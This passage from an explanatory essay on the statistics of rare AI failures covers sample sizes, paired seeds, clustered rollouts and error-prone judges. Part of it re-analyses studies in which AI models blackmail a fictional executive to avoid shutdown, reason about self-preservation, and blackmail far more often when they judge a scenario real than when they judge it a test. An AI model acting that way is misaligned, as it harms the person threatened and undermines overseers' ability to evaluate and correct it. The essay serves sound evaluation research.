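| 50% and 60% | 10 | 1.2 | 385 |
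| 1% and 5% | 4 | 5 | 282 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 0.4 | 5 | 2,931 |
| 0.01% and 0.05% | 0.04 | 5 | 29,421 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 | 2 | 23,508 |
| 50% and 50.4% | 0.4 | 1.008 | 245,270 |

Detecting a given ratio between two failure rates takes about ten times as many rollouts when the failure is ten times rarer. But a difference of 0.4 percentage points is much easier to detect when failures are rare than when the rates are near one half, because estimates vary more there.

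The formula relies on the normal approximation, which slightly overstates power when counts are small. With 2,931 rollouts per condition, Fisher's test has about a 78 per cent chance of detecting this fivefold increase. That chance drops to about 20 per cent with 1,000 rollouts per condition and to less than 0.2 per cent with 250. At that size, a study would typically find no failures in one condition and one or none in the other.

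### "No effect found" and "no effect larger than d"

Finding no failures in 250 rollouts with an intervention and 250 without it does not show that the intervention has no effect on the failure. By Newcombe's interval, the intervention could still raise or lower the failure probability by about 1.5 percentage points. If the probability was 0.1 per cent without the intervention, an increase of that size would multiply it by sixteen.

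Before running a test to support a claim of no effect, the experimenter has to choose a difference, d, that is small enough to ignore. This is called the equivalence margin. "No effect" then means that the true difference lies between −d and d, a claim that data can contradict. The usual procedure tests separately whether the difference is below d and whether it is above −d, each at the 5 per cent level. For most types of confidence interval, this amounts to checking that the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies entirely between −d and d.

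When neither sample contains a failure, there is an exact shortcut. If the intervention raised the failure probability by d or more, the probability with it would be at least d, and the chance of seeing no failures in n rollouts would be at most (1 − d)^n. If it lowered the probability by d or more, the same bound would apply to the rollouts without it. The rule of three therefore applies, and 250 clean rollouts per condition are enough to establish that the difference is smaller than 1.19 percentage points in either direction. A margin of half a percentage point takes 598 per condition.

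When both conditions have the same failure probability p, the number of rollouts needed for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence is about

n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / d².

The constant is higher than before because the study has to pass both tests. If p is 1 per cent and the margin is half a percentage point, the formula gives about 6,800 rollouts per condition.

Ratios are harder still to estimate. If neither sample contains a failure, the risk ratio could be anything from zero to infinity. Showing that an intervention neither doubles nor halves a failure probability takes about 36 failures in each condition, or 36,000 rollouts per condition at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. That is twelve times the sample needed to detect a fivefold increase. If a study designed to detect large effects finds none, experimenters cannot use that result as evidence against moderate ones.

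### Running both conditions from the same seed

Some of the variation between rollouts has nothing to do with the intervention, because one maze or inbox may be harder than another. Experimenters can remove part of this variation by pairing rollouts, which means running each situation twice from the same random seed, once with the intervention and once without it. In DeepMind's maze, they would copy the saved state, move the pill in only one copy and give both copies the same seed.

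Only discordant pairs, where one run fails and the other does not, help to distinguish the two conditions. If the intervention has no effect, the failure in each discordant pair is equally likely to be in either condition. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Six discordant pairs with all the failures in the same condition give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, and five give 0.0625, so pairing does not reduce the minimum number of failures needed for p < 0.05.

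In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this test in a study of agents on a long computer-security task. They ran each seed three times, once with no extra message (baseline), once with a hint about a suspected obstacle (rescue), and once with an irrelevant message of the same number of bytes and lines (placebo). Comparing rescue with placebo separates the effect of the hint from the effect of interrupting the agent. The main outcome was whether the agent reached a particular intermediate checkpoint.

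| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Usable pairs | 87 | 91 |
| Reached the checkpoint with the hint | 83 | 72 |
| Reached it with the placebo | 57 | 90 |
| Reached it only with the hint | 29 | 1 |
| Reached it only with the placebo | 3 | 19 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.0000026 | 0.00004 |

The hint helped the older model and hindered the newer one, and neither result is plausibly due to chance. Shao and colleagues had used a five-seed pilot to help plan the sample size, and settled on 92 pairs for each model based on how many pairs they expected to disagree and in which direction. They excluded the pilot's results from the main analysis. Their conclusions held whether they counted all the runs lost to technical faults as successes or all as failures.

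The pilot shows how little five seeds can establish. The agent reached the checkpoint in four of five placebo runs and two of five baseline runs, which made it look as if any message helped. In the main study of the same model, the agent reached the checkpoint less often in placebo runs (55 of 85) than in baseline runs (62 of 85).

The published counts also show that the pairing hardly helped. If the two outcomes in each pair had been unrelated, about 54 of the older model's 87 pairs would have reached the checkpoint in both conditions (0.954 × 0.655 × 87 = 54.4), and 54 did. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, would have given a p-value of about 0.0000006, lower than McNemar's. The seed fixed the generated environment, but differences between environments apparently mattered much less than chance in the model's own choices.

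*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance between the paired outcomes, where n is the number of pairs. When outcomes have the same variance in both conditions, r paired runs are as informative as r/(1 − ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within pairs. A correlation of 0.9 therefore makes each paired run as informative as ten independent ones. With zero correlation, pairing has no benefit, and with negative correlation it is worse than using independent runs.

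Sharma's own example, a simulated economy of 100 households with and without a universal basic income, is among the more favourable cases for pairing. The seed controlled both the training of the government's policy and later events. Across 22 seeds, the correlations for output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one version, the estimated change in the wealth Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was −0.039. The 95 per cent interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Independent runs would have needed about twenty times the sample to match the width of the paired interval.

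Rare failures limit the benefit of pairing. If the failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, even perfect pairing leaves 0.4 per cent of pairs discordant, because one condition fails more often. The required sample then falls from about 2,900 rollouts per condition to about 1,950 pairs, a third fewer. Pairing reduces the sample by more when the two failure probabilities are close, and those comparisons also need the largest samples.

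### Sharing a language model's random choices

For a language model, the seed can also control the choice of words. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, and a separate procedure called the sampler picks one. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a common sampler that draws a random number for each possible token, divides the token's probability by that number and picks the token with the largest result. Because the random numbers follow an exponential distribution, the sampler picks each token with the probability the model computed.

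If two runs share these numbers and compute the same probabilities, they pick the same token. If the probabilities differ slightly, they usually still do. Take a model that must answer with one of two tokens and gives the bad answer with probability 10 per cent under one prompt and 12 per cent under another. With independent sampling, 19.6 per cent of pairs are discordant, some in each direction. With shared random numbers only 2 per cent are, and all of them go the same way. The variance of the estimated difference is then ten times lower. (With a single token, an experimenter who can read the model's probabilities does not need to sample at all.)

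*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much sharing random numbers between models reduces the number of samples needed on benchmarks. For two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions in computer science, it took 40 per cent fewer samples to estimate the difference with the same error. The reduction reached 75 per cent for sufficiently similar models and vanished for very different ones, because their scores were uncorrelated.

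These figures are for two models answering the same prompt. Behavioural experiments usually give one model two prompts, but the technique also applies there. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a system for generating alternative versions of student writing, recovers random numbers that could have produced an existing text and replays them under a modified prompt. How many rollouts this saves will depend on how far the edit changes the model's probabilities, and a small pilot can measure the correlation.

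Two runs with the same seed start with the same sequence of random numbers, but long transcripts can soon have little in common. Once the runs differ by one token, the model computes later probabilities from different texts, and an extra word in one run shifts every later token to a different set of random numbers. A simulated environment has the same problem if it takes its random numbers from a single stream, because one additional event in one run changes the numbers for all later events. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies paired rollouts in agent training, describes a remedy that ties each random number to a named event instead of its place in the stream. It also gives a counterexample to the claim that pairing always reduces variance.

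Researchers define paired rollouts in different ways. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines them as two runs that share the task state, the responses of outside services and the environment's randomness, while the model samples its text independently in each. That definition suits agents behind commercial interfaces, where the experimenter may be unable to control the sampler. A report should state which parts of the run the seed controlled, and each pair should have its own seed. In one experiment in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, giving all questions in a pass the same seed pushed Qwen2.5-7B's answers towards the same letters. The proportions of A, B, C and D then varied between passes almost twelve times as much as they would have if the answers had been independent.

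Sharing random numbers leaves each condition's own failure probability unchanged, so the expected difference between them stays the same. But it can change a win rate, which is how often one model's response beats another's, because that depends on how the experimenter pairs the responses. Benz and colleagues had a strong model judge which of two responses was better. With independent sampling, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place, but with shared random numbers the original ranked first alone. Researchers should therefore not mix win rates from the two designs.

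Shared randomness can also reduce the number of responses that need scoring. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that when matched responses are all identical, they contribute nothing to the difference, so nobody has to score them.

When the intervention is a prompt edit, the equivalent of Shao and colleagues' placebo is an edit that should make no difference. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes paraphrasing about the same share of tokens as the edit under study changes, or adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence at the start. It also samples the unchanged prompt repeatedly to measure how much the output varies without any edit. If renaming a variable changes the failure rate no more than a paraphrase does, the experimenter has shown that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that the name matters.

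### What a published null result could have missed

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which includes a scenario that researchers have reused many times. A model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will shut the model down that afternoon. Some models threaten to expose him. Their written reasoning often mentions survival, which suggests that the motive is self-preservation.

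Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether those sentences influence the decision. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail. For each sentence in a trace, they kept the text before it, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the outcomes with those of continuations that kept the sentence. Models often return to an idea after the sentence expressing it is removed, so the main measure counted only continuations in which the content of the sentence never came back.

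Sentences about survival were the easiest to remove and had a negligible effect, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues measured the effect as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions of outcomes are identical and grows as they become more different. For survival sentences, it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the continuations end in blackmail, that corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate.

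For a single sentence, 100 continuations on each side are far too few to establish an effect that small. With a blackmail rate near one half, they give 80 per cent power only for a difference of about 20 points or more. The measure also discards continuations in which the replacement resembles the original sentence. If that removes half of the replacement continuations, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 24 points.

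Chance also inflates the divergence. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution, with two common outcomes, have an average divergence of about 0.01, several times the published values. With six equally common outcomes, the number of categories that Macar and colleagues used, the average would be about 0.05. Averages as low as 0.001 to 0.003 would therefore require pooling many continuations before calculating the divergence, or continuations that nearly all ended the same way. If nearly all of them ended in blackmail whatever the sentence, no single sentence could have changed the outcome much.

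Pooling continuations across traces makes smaller effects detectable, but the number of traces limits how small. Suppose each of a model's 20 traces contains one survival sentence, and removing it has the same effect in every trace. The 2,000 continuations on each side could reveal a difference of about 4 points. If the effect varies between traces with a standard deviation of 10 points, the detectable average difference is nearly 8 points, and more continuations of the same traces would reduce it only to about 6. The sample could also miss an uncommon pattern entirely. If survival sentences are decisive in 3 per cent of traces that lead to blackmail, a sample of 20 such traces has a 54 per cent chance of including none in which they are decisive.

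The divergence can also be small when the rate of a rare outcome changes by a large ratio. A rise in blackmail from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent gives a divergence of only 0.0004, well below the values that Macar and colleagues call negligible. This matters little for traces chosen because they ended in blackmail, but it would matter to anyone who applied the same threshold to a rare failure.

Counting only continuations in which the idea never returns creates a different problem, because whether it returns depends on what the model does after the intervention. Continuations that never mention survival again may differ from the rest in other ways, such as by being shorter or settling early on a polite appeal. The comparison is then partly conditional on what the model did later, even though the experiment began with a real intervention. Macar and colleagues also inserted survival sentences into the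 reasoning and again found effects near zero, which supports their conclusion without this filter. However, an added sentence can't raise the blackmail rate much if the rate is already high.

Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. They are right to be cautious, because deleting a sentence about survival leaves the threat of shutdown in the emails. Their data make it unlikely that such sentences are usually decisive in traces like these. To claim that the average effect is below 5 percentage points when the blackmail rate is near one half, they would need about 1,700 independent continuations per condition, and more if the effect varies between traces.

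### Blackmail and the belief that the scenario is real

Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude whether the scenario was real or an evaluation. According to their summary, which the commentator thezvi reproduces in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was an evaluation. Even with only 30 runs in each group, a gap of 48.5 points would have a p-value below 0.001, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation.

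The two figures are nevertheless conditional probabilities, like the 0.996 for agent A in its natural mazes. The researchers asked for a conclusion but did not set it, and whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have influenced its decision. Suppose, for example, that some runs reason hastily and others carefully. Hasty runs blackmail 61 per cent of the time and careful ones 0.4 per cent, whatever they believe about the scenario. If 90 per cent of the runs that conclude "real" are hasty, and 10 per cent of those that conclude "evaluation", then the rates are

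0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.55 for "real", and

0.1 × 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.065 for "evaluation".

These invented numbers reproduce the published result exactly, even though changing the belief would have no effect. An inclination to blackmail could also cause the belief, if it leads the model, through its own reasoning, to treat the situation as real. The belief may well affect behaviour, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

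*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an experiment that tried to set the belief in a version of Qwen3.6-27B with additional training, in the same blackmail scenario. The experimenters stated that the mailbox was a live company account and that an automatic scheduler sent the notices about the time. They put this statement in a special section for facts, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message.

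| Where the prompt said that the scenario was real | Blackmail | Difference from no statement, in points | 95% Newcombe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 120 | | |
| Facts section | 8 of 120 | −4.2 | −11.7 to 3.2 |
| System prompt | 13 of 120 | 0 | −8.1 to 8.1 |
| User's message | 20 of 120 | 5.8 | −3.0 to 14.7 |

The experimenters were right to conclude only that the statement did not clearly change the blackmail rate. The intervals rule out an increase of 48 points for this model, but the statement in the user's message could still have more than doubled the rate. With 120 runs per condition, the experiment had 80 per cent power to detect an increase from 11 to about 24 per cent, and less power to detect a smaller one.

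The largest difference is between the facts section, with 8 blackmails, and the user's message, with 20. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but four conditions allow six comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.16. A new experiment could test whether the placement matters.

The manipulation was also weak. The model seldom remarked that the scenario was a test, so there was little suspicion for the statement to remove. Telling a model something does not guarantee that it believes it, and the experiment directly measures only the effect of the statement. In the same setup, a system prompt goal that put results above ethics did raise the blackmail rate. Detecting that effect makes the null result more credible, but it doesn't show that the experiment could detect a change in belief.

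The two studies also used different models, and the effect of Shao and colleagues' hint reversed between generations of the same product line. Anthropic has since run simulations of agentic misalignment on more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. To test the 2025 comparison directly, researchers would take a model that often suspects it is being tested, change that suspicion in randomly chosen runs, and confirm that the model's stated belief changed. They would then compare blackmail rates by assigned condition, not by whether the model concluded it was being tested.

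## What if rollouts are not independent, or the scoring is wrong?

The intervals and sample sizes so far assume that every rollout is an independent draw and that the scorer labels each one correctly. Few evaluations of language models meet both conditions. Experimenters usually write a limited number of scenarios, run each one many times, and use another language model to score the rollouts.

### Twenty-five scenarios, forty rollouts each

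Rollouts from the same scenario tend to resemble each other. If an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction once, it will probably misread it again, so the fortieth rollout adds little information to the first few. Statisticians call the rollouts from one scenario a cluster, and measure their resemblance by the intraclass correlation r, the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. It is 0 if every scenario has the same failure probability, and 1 if the agent always fails in some scenarios and never in the others.

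The design effect is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For clusters of m rollouts each, it is

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 25 scenarios, 40 rollouts of each and a correlation of 0.3 between rollouts of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. The 1,000 rollouts then have an effective sample size of 1,000/12.7, or about 79, and a confidence interval should be 3.6 times as wide as the usual formula gives. More rollouts of the same scenarios would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 25/0.3, or about 83.

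A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.896, so the benchmark was equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. For a model that answers 75 per cent correctly, this correlation widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

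Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard remedy from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (usual) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores within a cluster and s̄ is the overall average. If two scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, their products are positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the usual one, which leaves the information of about 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 per cent larger. The correlation depends on the test and the model, so an experimenter has to measure it.

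### When there are no failures to correlate

If all 1,000 rollouts are clean, the correlation r cannot be measured, because the variance is zero both between and within scenarios, which makes r equal to 0/0. The clustered standard error is also zero, like the Wald interval's, and it can be too small even when some rollouts fail. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that intervals based on the clustered standard error fall short of their stated coverage when there is little data.

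A clean result therefore supports quite different upper bounds, depending on what the experimenter assumes about the scenarios:

| Assumption about the 25 scenarios | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 rollouts are independent | 0.30% |
| r = 0.3, with failure rates that vary smoothly between scenarios (a beta distribution) | 1.6% |
| r = 0.3, because the agent fails about a third of the time in a few scenarios and never in the rest | 3.7% |
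| Nothing, except that the scenarios are independent draws | 11.3% |

The two middle rows have the same correlation, but their results differ by more than a factor of two. When a few scenarios contain all the failures, a set of 25 scenarios can easily miss them. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which corresponds to the second row. Kaur also warns against entering an effective sample size such as 79 into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials. Doing so here would give about 3.7 per cent, as in the third row. Neither calculation is defensible without evidence that the correlation is 0.3, which a sample with no failures does not provide.

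The bottom row doesn't depend on it. A scenario counts as "failing" if 40 rollouts of it would reveal at least one failure. The experimenter drew 25 scenarios and found none that fail, so the exact 95 per cent upper bound on the share of failing scenarios is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3 per cent. If that share of scenarios were failing and the agent failed every time in them, its overall failure probability would also be 11.3 per cent, nearly forty times the bound calculated by treating the 1,000 rollouts as independent.

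Scenarios can also resemble each other. If the 25 scenarios came from five templates, a cautious analyst would count them as five, and the bound would rise to 45 per cent. In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, which is whatever the experimenter drew independently.

### More scenarios or more repeats

The same 1,000 rollouts can support different claims, depending on how the experimenter divides them. The table assumes that all of them are clean.

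| Scenarios × repeats | Effective sample size if r = 0.3 | Bound on the failure probability across scenarios, for any r | Bound within one tested scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 200 × 5 | 455 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 100 × 10 | 270 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 25 × 40 | 79 | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| 1 × 1,000 | 3 | 95% | 0.30% |

To show that an agent rarely deletes files it should keep, an experimenter needs many scenarios, because the claim covers a whole class of situations. If the claim is instead that one particular prompt makes the agent delete files, the experimenter needs many repeats of that prompt. The replays of the Mythos 5 transcript are good evidence about what happens from one starting point, but they provide almost no evidence about how common such starting points are.

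Miller gives the general rule. If each of n questions gets K answers, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

Repeats reduce only the second term. When the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, is no substitute because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour under study and can move variance from the second term into the first, where repeats can't reduce it.

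Some repeats are still worth having. If ten of 1,000 scenarios fail when each runs once, the agent may always fail in those ten, or it may fail 1 per cent of the time in every scenario. Repeats would help show which, and the repair would differ. Scenarios also cost money to write. If a new scenario costs as much as c rollouts, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from running each scenario about √(c(1 − r)/r) times. With r = 0.3 and c = 20, this is about seven.

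Correlation between rollouts of the same scenario can help a causal claim if both conditions use the same scenarios. Suppose each condition has 500 rollouts, 20 from each of 25 scenarios. If the two conditions use different scenarios, the design effect makes the variance of the difference 6.7 times what independent rollouts would give. If they use the same 25 and the intervention has the same effect in each, the differences in difficulty cancel and the variance is 0.7 times the independent figure. *Who Gets Named* compares models that answered the same prompts, so it tests for a difference by shuffling outcomes within each prompt. Applying the design effect to the interval would make it wider when it should be narrower. As with the blackmail traces, more repeats of each scenario won't help much if the intervention's effect varies between scenarios.

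Published results often leave it unclear whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 harmful prompts with five sampled responses to each. It reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. As a share of prompts, 4/328 has an exact 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of bad ones among the 1,640. If one bad response in five was enough to count a prompt, there could have been from 4 to 20 bad responses, or 0.24 to 1.22 per cent of the total.

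### How much results vary between repeats

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of the 20 answers in 92.5 per cent of cases. When answers were compared only with the majority label of the five at the same temperature, they matched in 98.7 per cent of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

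Larsen concludes that single answers are insufficient for safety evaluation and recommends at least three per request. That is right for labelling individual requests, but estimating the average compliance rate doesn't require repeated answers. One answer to each of 876 requests gives an unbiased estimate of that average, and adding new requests would improve it more than repeating the same ones.

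The majority label is also the wrong target for rare failures. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, the request counts as a refusal, and a single compliant answer counts as an error. Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, and calculates that in 69 per cent of these an attacker could expect to succeed within five attempts. If a model complies with a request 1 per cent of the time, a tester who samples 20 answers would miss it 82 per cent of the time.

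In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model control simulated robots in 54 task variants, with 50 rollouts of each. The model scored 34.59 out of 100, with credit for partial success. They then drew six rollouts per variant at random, 10,000 times, and recomputed the score each time. The middle 95 per cent of these scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51, so a study with six rollouts per variant, or 324 in total, could be off by three or four points.

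In the paper's main comparison, the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 31.39 with six rollouts per task and no depth information, against a published 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra running in different software. Chance could account for the 2.4-point gap. Yuan and colleagues kept the 54 variants fixed, so the range from the 50-rollout experiment shows only how much the score would move if someone repeated the same tasks. A new set of tasks could move it further.

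### When the scorer makes mistakes

Scoring requires a definition of success or failure, and laboratories seldom share one. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that 98 stated a success criterion, no two of them the same. One paper required the hand to hold an object for 20 seconds and another for half a second. In a third, the experimenters measured the error when the robot's own controller predicted that it had reached the goal and stopped, so the system being tested determined when it was scored.

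Even with a fixed definition, a judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable rollouts that it passes. If the true failure probability is p, the judge flags

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

of all rollouts. Suppose p is 0.1 per cent and the judge catches every failure but has a specificity of 99 per cent. It then flags 0.1 + 0.999 = 1.1 per cent of rollouts, eleven times the true rate, and ten of every eleven flags are false alarms.

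False alarms also make causal effects harder to detect. If an intervention raises the true rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, this judge flags 1.1 per cent of rollouts without it and 1.5 per cent with it, so a fivefold increase looks like a rise of about a third. Detecting the difference with 80 per cent power takes about 12,800 rollouts per condition, rather than the 2,900 needed with error-free scoring.

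When a judge misses failures, a sample with no flags puts a weaker limit on the failure rate p. If the judge never raises false alarms but misses a fifth of failures, the sample limits 0.8 × p rather than p, so the upper bound on p rises by a quarter. For 250 rollouts, it rises from 1.19 to 1.49 per cent. The judge's sensitivity is itself an estimate, though. A judge that caught 16 of 20 known failures could have a true sensitivity as low as 56 per cent, which would raise the bound to 2.1 per cent. If the judge can't recognise a failure mode at all, a sample with no flags puts no limit on how often that mode occurs.

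Asking the same judge to score an answer repeatedly does little to correct its errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and even unlimited verdicts would give no more than two would. When a statistical model treated the ten verdicts as independent, its 95 per cent intervals for the rate of false acceptances missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings tested.

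### Correcting the count with human labels

If the experimenter knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, solving the formula above for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is the rate at which the judge flags true failures minus the rate at which it flags acceptable rollouts. When it is near zero, the flags contain almost no information and the correction magnifies every error.

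If a judge with 80 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity flags 11 of 1,000 rollouts, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is (0.011 − 0.010)/0.79, or 0.13 per cent. With nine flags, the estimate would be negative. With 11 flags and a specificity half a percentage point higher, at 99.5 per cent, it would rise about sixfold to 0.75 per cent.

The correction needs human labels for two groups, true failures to estimate the sensitivity and acceptable rollouts to estimate the specificity. At this rate, a random sample of 1,000 rollouts will contain about one true failure, so the failures have to come from elsewhere. Often people stage them, and staged failures may be easier for the judge to spot. Estimating the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 rollouts that people have confirmed as acceptable. In labelling that many, they would also find about 150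 real failures and could estimate the rate without the judge.

Prediction-powered inference needs only one random sample of rollouts with both a human label and a judge's label. It takes the share of all rollouts that the judge flags and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label in that sample. If the judge flags 1.1 per cent of all rollouts, and in a sample of 1,000 it flags 11 while people find one failure, the estimate is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1 per cent. The method makes no assumption about how the judge errs. Arawjo's evalstats package uses it to correct nine common significance tests and will not run with fewer than 15 human labels.

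Fifteen labels are too few to help with a rare failure. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, 98.5 per cent of samples of that size contain no failure. For the judge in this example, about 86 per cent contain no disagreement between the judge and the labels, in which case the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 1.1 per cent.

With a larger sample of 1,000 human labels, adding the judge makes the estimate three times less precise, because the judge makes many more errors than there are failures. The standard error of the correction is 0.32 percentage points, whereas the human labels alone would give 0.10. A refined version of the method avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the judge, but the gain is small. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile when the squared correlation between its labels and human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. For this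 judge, the value is 0.69 when 10 per cent of rollouts fail and 0.06 when 0.1 per cent do. Estimating the higher failure rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 280 human labels with the judge and 900 without. The lower rate would take about 94,000 with the judge and 100,000 without.

It usually makes more sense to have people check every flagged rollout and a random sample of the rest. In 100,000 rollouts, the judge would flag about 1,080, and people would confirm about 80 of those as real failures. If they then checked 3,000 of the unflagged rollouts and found no failures, at most about 0.1 per cent of the unflagged rollouts would be failures. The overall failure rate would be between roughly 0.08 and 0.18 per cent, before allowing for sampling error in the 80 confirmed failures. This would take about 4,100 human labels.

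### A causal effect created by the judge

Scoring errors can create a false causal effect when the judge's error rates differ between conditions, whereas equal error rates only shrink the measured effect. Suppose a system prompt that asks for detailed explanations leaves the true failure rate at 0.1 per cent, but the judge wrongly flags more long answers, so its specificity falls from 99 to 97 per cent. It then flags about 1.1 per cent of rollouts without the prompt and 3.1 per cent with it. With 1,000 rollouts per condition, 11 flags against 31 give a p-value of about 0.003, and a larger experiment would make the false effect look more certain.

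Scoring error can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is. Suppose an agent fails in 2 per cent of rollouts with or without an instruction to keep reports brief, but the instruction reduces the judge's sensitivity from 80 to 40 per cent. The measured failure rate then falls from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent, even though the instruction prevents no failures.

Larsen's data show that a judge's reliability can depend on which responses it labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge, gave conflicting labels to 0.44 per cent of pairs of character-for-character identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and to 3.61 per cent of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparison of how consistently the two models refuse would therefore partly reflect the judge's inconsistency.

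High agreement with human raters is weak protection against scoring errors. If the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every failure. Arawjo describes an imagined study in which a real judge produced a highly significant but false result, although it had reached "substantial agreement" with human raters on the usual scale. The imagined researchers had taken sensible precautions, including several judges and a separate validation set.

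A correction must also allow the judge's error rates to differ between conditions. Zhang and Martinez's model for estimating treatment effects from a judge's labels assumes that these rates don't depend on the treatment, and that assumption fails here. The experimenter needs human labels for a random sample of rollouts from each condition, a separate correction for each condition, and raters who don't know which condition a rollout came from.

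### Beyond the test

Even when scenarios are independent and scoring is perfect, an interval describes only the situations from which the experimenter sampled. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all failures occur in situations that are extremely rare in the test but make up nearly all of actual use. In that case, a test of any size could find no failures.

Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. But those queries come mostly from ordinary users, and harmful test prompts may be much closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

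An explicit assumption can restore a bound on failures in use. If no kind of situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, and the system behaves the same way in both, its failure probability in use is at most ten times that in the test. A bound of 0.3 per cent in the test then becomes 3 per cent in use. The assumption fails if any situation that occurs in use is missing from the test.

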